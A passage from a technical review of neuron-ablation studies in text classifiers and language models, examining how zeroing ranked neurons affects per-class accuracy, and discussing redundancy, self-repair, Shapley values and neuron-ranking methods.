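| 95% | 0.147 | 0.311 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

BERT's score is the same at every step from 5% to 30%, so increasing the number of zeroed neurons from about 460 to more than 2,700 probably changed few or none of its predicted labels. DistilBERT's curve is even flatter, but according to a note on another experiment, the probe gave every DistilBERT neuron zero importance. If the sweep used the same probe, the neurons were zeroed in an arbitrary order, and the curve shows only the effect of zeroing arbitrary neurons.

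The paper gives two baselines for BigBird, 0.785 in the table of sweeps and 0.831 in the table of baselines. Zeroing 20% of the neurons seems to improve accuracy when measured from the first baseline, but changes nothing when measured from the second. The malware accuracies in the paper are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 test logs. With that many logs, the gap between the two baselines amounts to two or three logs, and most of the small rises and dips in the upper half of the sweep table amount to about one log or less.

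Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues liken BigBird's performance at 50% to a coin flip, but random guesses among five classes would be right only about 20% of the time. BigBird still had useful information about the classes at that point. At 95% it probably had none. A classifier that gives every item the same label has a weighted F1 of

2s² / (1 + s)

where s is the share of items that really belong to that class. If 11 of the 50 logs belong to it, the result is 0.079, the final score of both BigBird and Longformer. Both models had probably collapsed onto a default class.

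### Sweeps aimed at one class

BigBird showed the clearest class-specific effect. Zeroing the top 40% of the neurons ranked for TheTick reduced that class's F1 to zero with little harm to the other classes. Zeroing the neurons ranked for Bashlite lowered the Bashlite score but left normal activity at a perfect score. Making RansomwarePoC fail required zeroing many more neurons.

The neurons zeroed in TheTick's own run were largely dispensable for the other four classes. But TheTick's score also fell sharply when the target was another class, so it may fail early no matter which neurons are zeroed. Its score after zeroing 40% of the neurons ranked for each of the other classes would help settle this.

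By the end of the sweeps, little of the selectivity remained. Each cell below gives the final F1 of the target class, followed by the weighted F1 over all five classes:

| Target class | BERT | DistilBERT | BigBird | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bdvl | 0.167 / 0.166 | 0.444 / 0.212 | 0.200 / 0.220 | 0.364 / 0.253 |
| RansomwarePoC | 0.800 / 0.528 | 0.909 / 0.348 | 0.250 / 0.071 | 0.000 / 0.332 |
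| TheTick | 0.000 / 0.242 | 0.730 / 0.489 | 0.000 / 0.034 | 0.588 / 0.425 |
| Normal | 0.923 / 0.455 | 0.000 / 0.481 | 0.222 / 0.326 | 0.400 / 0.384 |
| Bashlite | 0.533 / 0.328 | 0.182 / 0.195 | 0.000 / 0.034 | 0.462 / 0.355 |

When the target was TheTick, BigBird ended with an overall F1 of 0.034, the score a model gets by giving all 50 logs the same label when that label is correct for only 7. This final score doesn't show the selective effect at 40%, but that effect is less robust than the 40% result alone would suggest.

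In 12 of the 20 runs, the target class had a higher F1 after ablation than the average over all classes. BERT, for example, still scored 0.923 on normal activity after losing the neurons ranked highest for it, while the other classes did much worse. BERT was not simply defaulting to normal activity, because a default class collects many false positives, which lower its F1. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues interpret such cases as evidence that models specialise unevenly, with some classes relying on a few neurons and others on many. An equally good explanation is that the ranking missed the neurons BERT uses to recognise normal activity.

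On GoEmotions, zeroing 60% of the neurons in the global ranking cut weighted F1 from 0.860 to 0.300. The best of several single-class runs raised it above that 0.860 baseline, to 0.882. Luck alone could explain this increase, because the highest of several noisy scores will often exceed the baseline. The paper suggests instead that removing some neurons may reduce redundancies or spurious correlations.

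The test set was also very small. The paper reports that one attack on the classifier moved 8 messages, or 16%, to a target class, which implies a total of 50. Another attack put 65% of all predictions in the target class, which is impossible with 50 messages because 65% of 50 is not a whole number. Both figures fit a total of 60, with ten messages per emotion, if the 16% is a share of the 50 messages outside the target class. With either total, a rise of 0.022 amounts to one or two messages.

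### What a flat curve can hide

Wide starting margins can keep accuracy flat for a long stretch before it falls, even in a classifier with no spare neurons, so a curve of this shape does not by itself establish redundancy. If every test item starts with a margin of 4 and each 1% of neurons zeroed lowers the margin by 0.1, accuracy stays at 100% until the share zeroed reaches 40%, then drops to zero.

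Plotting the mean margin alongside accuracy helps distinguish these explanations, since in this example the margin falls steadily from the first step. If the margin also stays flat, either the classifier doesn't use those neurons or something else is making up for them.

When two neurons carry the same signal and a later step saturates, zeroing one of them can leave the margin almost unchanged. BERT's pooling layer applies tanh, which hardly changes once its input is large. In a simplified version with two hidden-state coordinates, A and B, one pooled number is tanh(A + B), and World's logit is 1 plus four times that number. The other logits are 2 for Sports and 1 each for Business and Sci/Tech. On a World article, A and B are both 3.

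| Zeroed | Pooled number | World logit | Margin | Probability of World | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 0.92 | World |
| A or B | 0.995 | 4.98 | 2.98 | 0.92 | World |
| Both | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.17 | Sports |

Zeroing both neurons changes the label from World to another class, but zeroing only one has almost no effect. An experimenter who tested them one at a time would therefore discard both, even though the World label depends on the pair.

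*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates this problem to a long-standing one in the philosophy of causation, called overdetermination. If two people throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once, either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. A network may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and single ablations will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

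Mueller also recommends the reverse test, setting a neuron to a high value on inputs where it is normally inactive. On an article where A and B are both zero, setting A to 3 would raise World's logit by almost 4, revealing A's effect. It is unclear how often networks contain pairs like this. Mueller thinks several causes of one output usually add up, so that each has a measurable effect of its own, and in 2024 knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

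### Later layers that compensate

Later layers of a network can also make up for the loss of an earlier one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B while it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer.

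Late MLP layers compensated differently. In the intact model they often lower the logit of the leading answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a component as unimportant just because ablating it has little effect, and add that the model is more likely to compensate for the loss of important components.

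Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the actual change in a logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct contribution. If an attention head contributes 0.5 to the correct token and the logit falls by only 0.2 after its removal, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They traced part of this to small groups of MLP units that had been offsetting the head's contribution. For one head in Llama-7B, the unit that compensated most made up for a tenth of the head's contribution in more than 40% of cases, but which unit this was varied between texts. In Pythia-160M, no unit ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was greatest. A ranking averaged over a whole class could easily miss units that compensate on only some texts.

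The most thoroughly documented backups are in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads help supply the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the margin between the two names is originally 2.57 and that ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight other heads make up for most of the loss. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

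Researchers disagree about whether such backups are idle until the ablation. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many compensating components are counterweights, which already oppose the ablated component in the intact model and oppose it less when its signal weakens. In each of the four language models they tested on judging statements true or false, one or two MLP units carried more than half of the evidence for the verdict, far fewer than the thousands of neurons in the malware sweeps.

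They changed these units' values in steps, from the normal value to the value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. If a backup switched on only after a loss, its contribution would stay flat for several steps and then rise. For 68 of the 81 later components they tested, the contribution instead followed a nearly straight line:

contribution = a + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the normal value, 0 for the midpoint between the two statements and −1 for the opposite value. The slope is γ, and a is the component's contribution at the midpoint. A negative γ means that the component opposes the verdict more when the signal is stronger, which was true of 52 of the 68 components. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well.

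This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those models, but it comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer. Seven of the ten GPT-2 Small heads that the method could test also behaved as counterweights. Whether the compensating parts are counterweights or dormant backups, the effect of ablating a component understates its contribution. The difference matters more when looking for those parts, because an experimenter can find counterweights in the intact model by varying the signal they respond to, but can find a truly dormant backup only after something else has failed.

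Researchers also haven't settled why networks compensate at all. An early explanation was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without it and still compensates. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can work around the damage. Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that each layer refines the prediction built up by earlier layers. On this view, a later layer that can do the same job as an earlier one does it whenever the earlier one has not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a theoretical result that ordinary training on hierarchically structured data tends to spread predictive power over several components, so that some can compensate for the loss of others.

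All these experiments used decoders that predict the next word, so it is still unknown how much fine-tuned classifiers repair themselves. Such repair can only happen in layers after the ablation, though. Haider and colleagues zeroed neurons in what seems to be BERT's last layer, where no later attention or MLP layer remained to compensate, so wide margins or duplicate neurons in the same layer must explain why so many predicted labels didn't change. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues zeroed coordinates throughout the model. A coordinate zeroed only at layer 5 can receive new values at layer 6, which may account for some of BERT's long flat stretch.

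### Measuring neurons in damaged networks

Since backups are hard to see in an intact network, Gong and colleagues look for them in a damaged one. They ablate each remaining component twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set S, and record how much its effect grows:

growth = (effect after removing S) − (effect in the intact model)

In the tanh example, zeroing B alone lowers the margin by 0.02. Once A is zeroed, zeroing B lowers it by 3.98, so the effect grows by 3.96. Zeroing a neuron that the classifier never uses would leave the margin unchanged whether or not A is zeroed. In the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can provably have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based on those three measurements can distinguish them.

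On the GPT-2 Small task, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model. To check that the method doesn't just respond to any damage, the researchers removed other sets of three heads that hurt the model about as much. The figure then fell to 40%, so removing those sets did not expose the backups.

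This method needs a starting set. The Shapley value does not, because it considers a neuron's contribution in every possible subnetwork. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide a reward fairly among cooperating players, and Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to the parts of image classifiers. If V(S) is the network's score when only the neurons in S are working, and n is the number of neurons, the value of neuron i is

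φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over all sets S of neurons that don't contain i, |S| is the number of neurons in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. When the score is accuracy on one class, the formula measures each neuron's importance for that class. The values of all the neurons add up to the difference in score between the full network and one with no working neurons. A neuron that never changes the score has a value of zero.

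Suppose the classifier recognises World articles when at least one of the neurons A and B is working. Adding A to an empty network raises accuracy on World from 0 to 1, but adding A when B is already working doesn't change it. A's average contribution is 0.5, and so is B's, although zeroing either one alone has no effect.

A Shapley value alone doesn't show whether a neuron is redundant. If the classifier needed both neurons to recognise World articles, each would again get 0.5, but zeroing either one would make the class fail. Zeroing a neuron with a high Shapley value on its own separates the two cases. Almost no effect suggests that another neuron duplicates it, while a large effect suggests that no other neuron can replace it.

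The exact formula is impractical to compute for real networks, because n neurons form 2ⁿ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou estimate its result by removing units in a random order, recording how much the score drops at each step, and averaging over many orders. They stop each run once the network barely works, and they do further runs only for units that might still be among the most important. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) also uses random orderings to estimate contributions of this kind.

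The number of units that must be removed depends heavily on how they are ranked. "Neuron Shapley: Discovering the Responsible Neurons" reports a test on Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 convolutional filters, in which each removed filter's output was replaced with its average. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Testing only random filters could therefore suggest that the network is highly redundant, even though removing the top-ranked 0.1% is enough to disable it.

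They also ranked filters for single classes, leaving out the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For pictures of carousels, removing ten filters cut accuracy to 20%, and removing twenty cut it to 8%. When a leading gradient-based method chose the filters, accuracy was 64% after removing ten and 40% after removing twenty. In the four classes they present, removing 40 filters severely reduced accuracy on the target class and left overall accuracy intact. However, the dataset has 1,000 classes, so a loss in a few of them would barely change overall accuracy.

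These figures don't prove that image networks are less redundant than text classifiers, because the malware sweeps also used a different ranking. A better ranking might have made those classes fail much sooner. A network's robustness can also depend on which filters are removed. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second image classifier with dropout, which encourages filters to work independently. It kept working after losing almost half of its filters, starting with the least valuable, but still failed when the 30 most valuable were removed.

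### More than one set can change the answer

A small set of neurons whose removal changes a label may not be the only such set. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines this question, following an example from the AI company Goodfire. Removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons did not change the answer. The example doesn't show whether all 18 had to be removed, or whether removing other neurons would also have worked.

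Yavuz studied groups of 12 MLP units in smaller models. Twelve units form only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one. The main experiment used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the final answer is Scar and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz overwrote the units with their values from the simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", instead of zeroing them. The margin was the logit of the final answer minus the logit of the intermediate answer.

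Across three models, overwriting all 12 units flipped the preference in 28 of 32 cases, and overwriting 12 random units never did. One or two units were enough in half of those 28 cases, and the most any case needed was eight. In 17 of the 28, Yavuz found two subsets with no units in common that each flipped the preference.

Such alternatives were more frequent when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a starting margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact split deserves little weight. The pattern is still what simple arithmetic predicts. If zeroing each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1, and the margin is 3.5, any four will flip the answer, so the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 7.5, the flip takes eight neurons, and any two sets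 of eight must share at least four. The neurons therefore look interchangeable in the first case and partly indispensable in the second, even though each lowers the margin by the same amount in both.

The measured effects were close to additive. On average, zeroing a subset of units had about 80% of the effect predicted by adding the units' separate effects. Duplicates or backups would have a joint effect larger than the sum, as with the heads in GPT-2 Small. The separate sets in Yavuz's experiment therefore seem to exist mostly because each removes enough of the margin. However, the selection favoured units with large individual effects, so it may have missed some backups.

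In another experiment, on questions about capital cities, a group of 12 units in Qwen3-0.6B passed every usual check but seemed to carry no information about which capital was correct. Zeroing the group lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units hardly changed it. The effects added up almost perfectly and carried over to rephrased and new questions. But the units had nearly the same values on every question, and replacing those values with ones from other capital questions made almost no difference. Zeroing had removed a constant signal that the model relies on. In a news classifier, zeroing neurons like these could lower the margin for Sports even if they carried no information about sport.

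In the Lion King experiment, by contrast, the chosen units worked about as well on other phrasings of the same question but had little effect on questions about other subjects. Yavuz recommends reporting the starting margin, the sizes of the subsets that suffice, and the effect of the whole group. The models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the experiments changed values only at the last position of the prompt.

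Larger parts of a network can be interchangeable too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two mechanisms for the task with Mary and John that each achieve perfect accuracy but overlap by only 4.1%. In contrast, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how language models represent whether something is alive, reports that after the components responsible were removed, the same search found no strong, compact replacement in any of four models. The search could still have missed a replacement spread thinly over many components, or one that a different dataset would reveal.

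## Neurons that serve a whole task in prompted models

A prompted model must infer its task and the permitted labels from the prompt, so some of its neurons may matter to every class without distinguishing between them. Ablating those neurons would lower every class's score, which may be why Llama lost most of its accuracy on all four AG-News classes, no matter which class was targeted.

The output probabilities help to separate this kind of damage from the loss of a single class. Let L be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted labels, and s the correct label's share of that total. Then

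P(correct) = L × s

Suppose L is 0.95 and s is 0.90 on a Sports article, so the model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.86. An ablation that lowers only L, to 0.10, reduces this probability to 0.09, as does one that lowers only s, to 0.095. After the first ablation, "Sports" still beats the other three labels, but the model will probably output a word that is not a label. After the second, the model still outputs a label, but the wrong one.

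A drop in L means that ablation has damaged the model's ability to do the task. In an encoder classifier, L is always 1. A drop in s is harder to interpret. If s falls only on Sports articles, the ablated neurons probably helped the model recognise sport, but if s falls on every kind of article, they may have helped it read the article or the instruction.

### Skill neurons

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) looked for MLP units that matter to a task in RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a soft prompt, 127 artificial input vectors placed in front of each text. The model then classified the text by filling in a missing word, where each possible word stood for a label.

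They ranked units by predictivity, which measures how well a single unit separates two classes:

1. At each prompt position, average the unit's activation over the training texts. This is its usual level there.
2. Use the unit as a classifier that answers "positive" when its activation is above that level, and measure its accuracy, Acc, on separate texts.
3. Take the larger of Acc and 1 − Acc, so that a unit that is reliably low on positive texts scores as well as one that is reliably high.
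4. Keep the score from the best prompt position, and average it over five separately trained prompts.

If a unit is above its usual level on 90 of 100 positive reviews and 15 of 100 negative ones, its predictivity is (90 + 85) / 200, or 0.875. A unit that is above its usual level on all 100 positive reviews and 25 of the negative ones gets the same score. Predictivity doesn't assign a unit to either class.

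For tasks with more than two classes, Wang and colleagues made several two-class problems and took equal numbers of units from each. They split the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which has three answers, into "entailment" against "contradiction" and "neutral" against the other two. They reduced AG-News to Business against Sports, and DBPedia to companies against athletes. Their AG-News results therefore don't cover World or Sci/Tech, and they leave out the pair that classifiers most often confuse, Business and Sci/Tech.

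The best single unit classified SST-2 sentences with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the full model with its soft prompt. On a three-class set of tweets, a classifier using the best unit from each of two subtasks reached 56.0%, compared with 70.0% for the full model.

To test whether the model used these units, the researchers added random noise (mean 0, standard deviation 0.1) to their activations. On all seven tasks, disturbing the top-ranked units lowered accuracy much more than disturbing random ones. On the tweets, disturbing the top units from two other sentiment datasets also lowered accuracy more than disturbing the top units from unrelated tasks. The top units therefore contribute something specific to sentiment, beyond helping the model answer prompts. In the same set-up, units that scored high on the selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues were no more important than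 random ones, so some of the old dispute over selectivity may stem from how researchers measured it.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy for each task but not for each class, and the effect of noise on a class doesn't reliably predict the effect of zeroing. Suppose a unit has the value 2 on positive reviews and 0 on negative ones, and pushes the model towards "positive". Zeroing it lowers the margins of positive reviews and doesn't change those of negative ones, which makes the unit seem to belong to the positive class. Adding noise raises some margins and lowers others in both classes, so it can reduce accuracy on both.

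### Changing a neuron's value by degrees

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measured the effect of moving a unit gradually away from its normal value. They shifted the values of single MLP units in seven models by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct word on factual questions, such as which city is the capital of Japan.

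For shifts of up to 2, the correct answer's probability changed almost linearly with the shift. In six of the seven models, at least 92% of the sampled units had a correlation of 0.95 or more between the shift and the change in probability. In Qwen2.5-7B, 65% did. For a unit whose activation stays within 2 of zero, the slope multiplied by the activation's distance from zero predicts the effect of zeroing the unit. About half of the slopes were positive and half negative, so zeroing a randomly chosen unit should raise the probability about as often as it lowers it.

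Measuring one slope takes 100 runs of the model. The paper's method, NeurGrad, estimates slopes from the gradient, with a correction to the gradient's sign. On Llama2-7B it took 0.16 seconds, compared with 19 seconds for integrated gradients, a standard method that adds up gradients over many small steps. NeurGrad's estimates correlated with the measured slopes at 0.81 in that model.

The effects of individual units roughly add up when many units change together. When the experimenters shifted 4,096 random units at once by up to 0.5 each, the sum of the estimated slopes predicted the change in probability with a correlation of at least 0.7. The prediction got worse with more units and larger shifts. Zeroing thousands of very active units may therefore have effects that adding up single-unit measurements would not predict.

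They also built MCEval8K, a benchmark of 22 multiple-choice tasks with up to 8,000 questions each, and used it to test whether the slopes could be used to predict the answers. For each question, every chosen unit votes for an answer according to its slopes for the possible answer words. Llama2-7B, given a few examples in the prompt, labelled 58.8% of AG-News articles correctly. The best vote based on the size of the slopes reached 68.9%, and a similar vote based on activations reached 84.9%, so the units contained more information about the topics than the model's answers showed.

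A third probe, which combined the units in decision trees, scored 81.2% on AG-News and exactly 100% on eight other tasks. On one of those eight, choosing the year in which a politician held a given post, the model itself was right 26% of the time. The probe's perfect score suggests that something about the test revealed the answers, so the other tree results also need caution.

The published accuracies are not broken down by class. A four-class accuracy of 68.9% could mean that the probe recognises every topic moderately well, or that it almost always misses one of them. The probes also involve no ablation, so they can't show how much worse the model would perform without the units.

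On a paraphrase recognition task, units chosen under one instruction worked almost as well under another, and changing the examples in the prompt also made little difference. But the probe became much less accurate when the permitted answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "a" and "b". A slope measures a unit's effect on one word, and a unit that supports "yes" need not support "b". So if ablation lowers the probability of "Sports", the units may have supported the word rather than the topic. Repeating the ablation with letters as labels would help to tell these apart. The ranking of Wang and colleagues depended less on the answer words, probably because predictivity is computed only from activations. Rankings made with different random answer words had an average correlation of 0.87.

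### Good and bad neurons

In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for MLP units that help or hinder a task. The four tasks were commonsense reasoning, naming the type of an entity, splitting sentences into phrases and classifying sentiment. Every question had four lettered options. For sentiment, these were positive, negative, neutral and "not sure", which they added as a wrong answer.

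They identified the units from only five examples per task. For each unit, they estimated how the correct option's share of the four options' probability changes as the unit's value rises from zero to its actual value. This score approximates the effect of zeroing that unit alone. A unit is good if its presence raises the share and bad if it lowers it. They discarded units that ranked among the best on one example and among the worst on another, added up the remaining units' scores across examples, and kept the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring units.

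A model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck, or because it favours a particular letter, so Li and colleagues presented each question three times with the options in different orders and added up each unit's scores over the three versions. The score of a unit that always favours "A" rises when A is correct but falls in the other versions. In testing, they counted a question as understood only if the model answered at least two of the three versions correctly. Random guessing would pass this test about 16% of the time, compared with 25% for a single question.

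They then either zeroed the units or doubled their values. The table gives accuracy on sentiment after they changed 100 units, calculated from the published relative changes:

| Model | Unaltered | Good units zeroed | Bad units zeroed | Good units doubled | Bad units doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | 56% | 19% | 70% | 68% | 19% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 54% | 29% | 71% | 73% | 32% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 57% | 54% | 58% | 59% | 45% |

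In the two smaller models, zeroing about 0.03% of the MLP units reduced accuracy to around chance, and zeroing a different 0.03% raised it by 14 to 17 points. In the larger model, zeroing either group had little effect. The same changes to 100 random units or to the 100 most active units never moved accuracy in the intended direction by more than 2.4% of its original value, on any task or model.

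In the paper's headline results, changing good and bad units together in LLaMA 2-7B lowered accuracy by 51.4% or raised it by 16.7%, relative to its original value and averaged over the four tasks. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues tried eleven mixtures of good and bad units and reported the best. The test questions also left unusual room for improvement, because LLaMA 2-7B had understood only half of them, whereas a classifier that starts at 95% accuracy can gain at most 5 percentage points.

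The paper gives no results by class, so readers cannot tell whether LLaMA 2-7B lost the ability to recognise positive, negative or neutral sentences, or all three. The model may have begun to answer "not sure" to most sentences, which would reduce accuracy on every class without showing that it could no longer distinguish them. The search may also have favoured some classes, because with five examples and three classes, at least one class supplied no more than one example.

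### How zeroing can raise accuracy

Zeroing a unit raises accuracy when the unit supported wrong answers more than right ones. For example, a unit that favours the letter A pushes the model toward a wrong answer whenever another letter is correct, whatever the sentiment of the sentence, so removing it could help every class.

A unit can also hinder the task because it supports one class too strongly. Suppose a model calls too many sentences positive, partly because one unit adds the same amount to that answer on every sentence. With equal numbers of sentences in each class, zeroing the unit might have this effect:

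| | Positive | Negative | Neutral | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% | 55% | 20% | 57% |
| After | 82% | 72% | 56% | 70% |

The overall gain of 13 points is about as large as the real gain in LLaMA 2-7B, but accuracy on positive sentences has fallen by 13 points. In a search by task, this unit would count as bad, while scoring the ablation by class would show the loss on positive sentences. Overall accuracy isn't enough to distinguish this case from the letter A example.

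*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a class-by-class test. It studies relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, and reports separately how switching off one relation's neurons affects that relation and others. Switching off more of a relation's neurons made the model fail on more facts of that kind and sometimes improved its answers about other relations. Some neurons served several relations, including ones that were not closely related. Relations are not classes in a classifier, but the improvement is what one would expect if neurons for one kind of answer sometimes interfere with another.

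Whether a unit is good or bad also depends on the task. When Li and colleagues changed units in LLaMA 2-7B to improve sentiment classification, accuracy on commonsense questions fell by 11.8% of its original value. Changing units to improve commonsense reasoning lowered sentiment accuracy by 18.3%.

### When every answer becomes less likely

The clearest evidence that some units help a model give any permitted answer comes from comparing two rankings. An earlier method, QRNCA, ranks units by their effect on the correct option's probability among all the tokens in the vocabulary. Li and colleagues instead compare the correct option only with the other three. In the formula above, QRNCA gives high scores to units that raise either L or s, while Li and colleagues' method gives them only to units that raise s.

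On 300 questions about entity types, using the first method's units to suppress the correct answer lowered its probability by 98.7% on average. But it also lowered the probability of the wrong options by 81.9%, and all four options became less likely in 272 of the questions. The model was becoming less likely to answer with any of the letters. With the good units from the second method, all four options became less likely in only 81 questions. Measuring only the correct option's probability would have made the first method look better at finding units for the right answer.

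Some units also appeared in the rankings for more than one task. Changing 100 of these shared units to impair LLaMA 2-7B reduced its accuracy on every task by 32% to 47% of the original value. After Li and colleagues excluded the shared units, the remaining ones mainly affected their own task. All four tasks used the same multiple-choice format, so the shared units may help with choosing a letter rather than with understanding language. Asking for the answers in words would test this.

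### Specific to a task or to a class

Comparing a set of units with randomly chosen ones can show that the set matters more than chance, but not that its units distinguish classes. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, zeroed 10% of the MLP units in Llama-2-7b after fine-tuning it on a mixture of tasks. They ranked units by the absolute value of the gradient of the model's error multiplied by the unit's value. This quickly estimates how much zeroing a unit would change the error, but not whether the error would rise or fall.

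Zeroing the task neurons lowered average accuracy across six classification tasks from 87.7% to 76.0%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 84.8%. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 84.6%, compared with 91.2% for random neurons. These results are reported only by task. If the two SST-2 classes were equally large, the 7.8-point drop could mean that each class lost 7.8 points, or that one lost almost 16 points and the other lost none.

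Leng and Xiong zeroed the units chosen for each task and tested the model on all six tasks. Performance fell most on the task the units were chosen for. Two of the six tasks were sentiment datasets, SST-2 and a set of Amazon reviews. If the units only separated positive from negative language, zeroing those chosen for one dataset should have harmed performance on the other about as much. It didn't, so at least some of the units seem to depend on the type of text or the wording of the prompt.

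*SelectInfer* (2026) offers weaker evidence for task-specific neurons, because it compares only which neurons are active. The most active 40% of neurons overlapped by 58.6% to 69.5% between batches of prompts from the same task, but by only 24% to 26% between tasks. If overlap means the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either, two random sets of that size would overlap by 25%, so different tasks shared about as many of their most active neurons as chance would produce. The comparison doesn't ablate neurons or separate classes, so it can't show that a class needs any of these neurons.

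### Outlier dimensions

A few hidden-state coordinates vary far more than the rest. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) defines an outlier dimension as a coordinate whose variance is at least five times the average. Earlier experiments had found that ablating such coordinates can severely damage a model. To find out why, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff fine-tuned eight models on five two-class tasks, then tried to classify the texts by whether the single coordinate with the highest variance was above or below a threshold.

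In GPT-2, this rule classified SST-2 sentences with 91.69% accuracy, against 91.77% for the full model. Averaged over the five tasks, relying on the one coordinate reduced GPT-2's performance by only 2.85% but BERT's by 16.33%. BERT also had useful coordinates, but they were not always the most variable ones. When the task was to judge whether a sentence answers a question, using BERT's most variable coordinate reduced the full model's performance by 22.66%, while using the fifth most variable reduced it by only 0.56%.

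The rule uses the coordinate to separate two classes, but zeroing the coordinate could make it look as if it served only one of them. Suppose the coordinate is about 60 on positive sentences and 20 on negative ones, the threshold is 40, and the classifier relies on nothing else. Zeroing the coordinate puts every sentence below the threshold, so accuracy falls to zero on the positive class and rises to 100% on the negative class. If the values were −20 and −60 and the threshold −40, the same ablation would reduce accuracy to zero on the negative class instead. The class that loses accuracy therefore depends on which side of the threshold zero lies.

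Rudman and colleagues did not ablate the coordinates or report accuracy by class. They showed that one coordinate can hold nearly all the information needed for the task, but not that the fine-tuned model depends on it. Haider and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 and SST2 suggests that it may not. The neurons they zeroed almost certainly included the outliers, yet the target class lost only 16.5 points on average. A classifier that relied on one coordinate alone would have given every sentence the same label once that coordinate was zeroed. The comparison is loose, however, because their GPT-2 was a different copy that answered with label words.

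## Whether rankings find the neurons that matter

An ablation tests only the neurons ranked near the top. If the model still recognizes a class afterward, as BERT did with normal activity in the malware sweep, the ranking may have picked the wrong neurons. Researchers have therefore compared the rankings themselves.

### Four ways to score a neuron

**Mean absolute activation** scores neuron j for class c by the typical size of its value on that class's texts:

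s_cj = mean(|h_j|, over texts in class c)

Haider and colleagues take absolute values because a strongly negative value can carry as much information as a strongly positive one.

**Probe weights** come from a linear probe that predicts the class. Dalvi and colleagues proposed this ranking in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* The score is |θ_cj|, the size of the probe's weight from neuron j to class c, and training minimises

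−Σ log P(correct class) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The last two terms, together called the elastic net, penalise large weights. The λ₁ term pushes many weights to zero, so when several neurons carry the same information, the probe tends to keep only one. The λ₂ term favours spreading the weight over the whole group.

The **difference of class means** needs no probe, so Antverg and Belinkov call it "probeless". If q_j(c) is the neuron's mean value on class c, its score is

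r_j = Σ |q_j(c) − q_j(c′)|, summed over all pairs of classes

This gives one ranking for the whole task, so a neuron that separates World from Business scores high even if the experimenter wants to ablate Sports. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that ranks neurons separately for each class, by their mean activation on that class minus their mean on everything else. The formula as printed doesn't take absolute values, so a neuron with unusually low activation on the class would rank at the bottom.

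**Gradient-based attribution** uses the model's output as well as the neuron's value. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, score a neuron on a single text by

a_j = |h_j × ∂ log p / ∂h_j|

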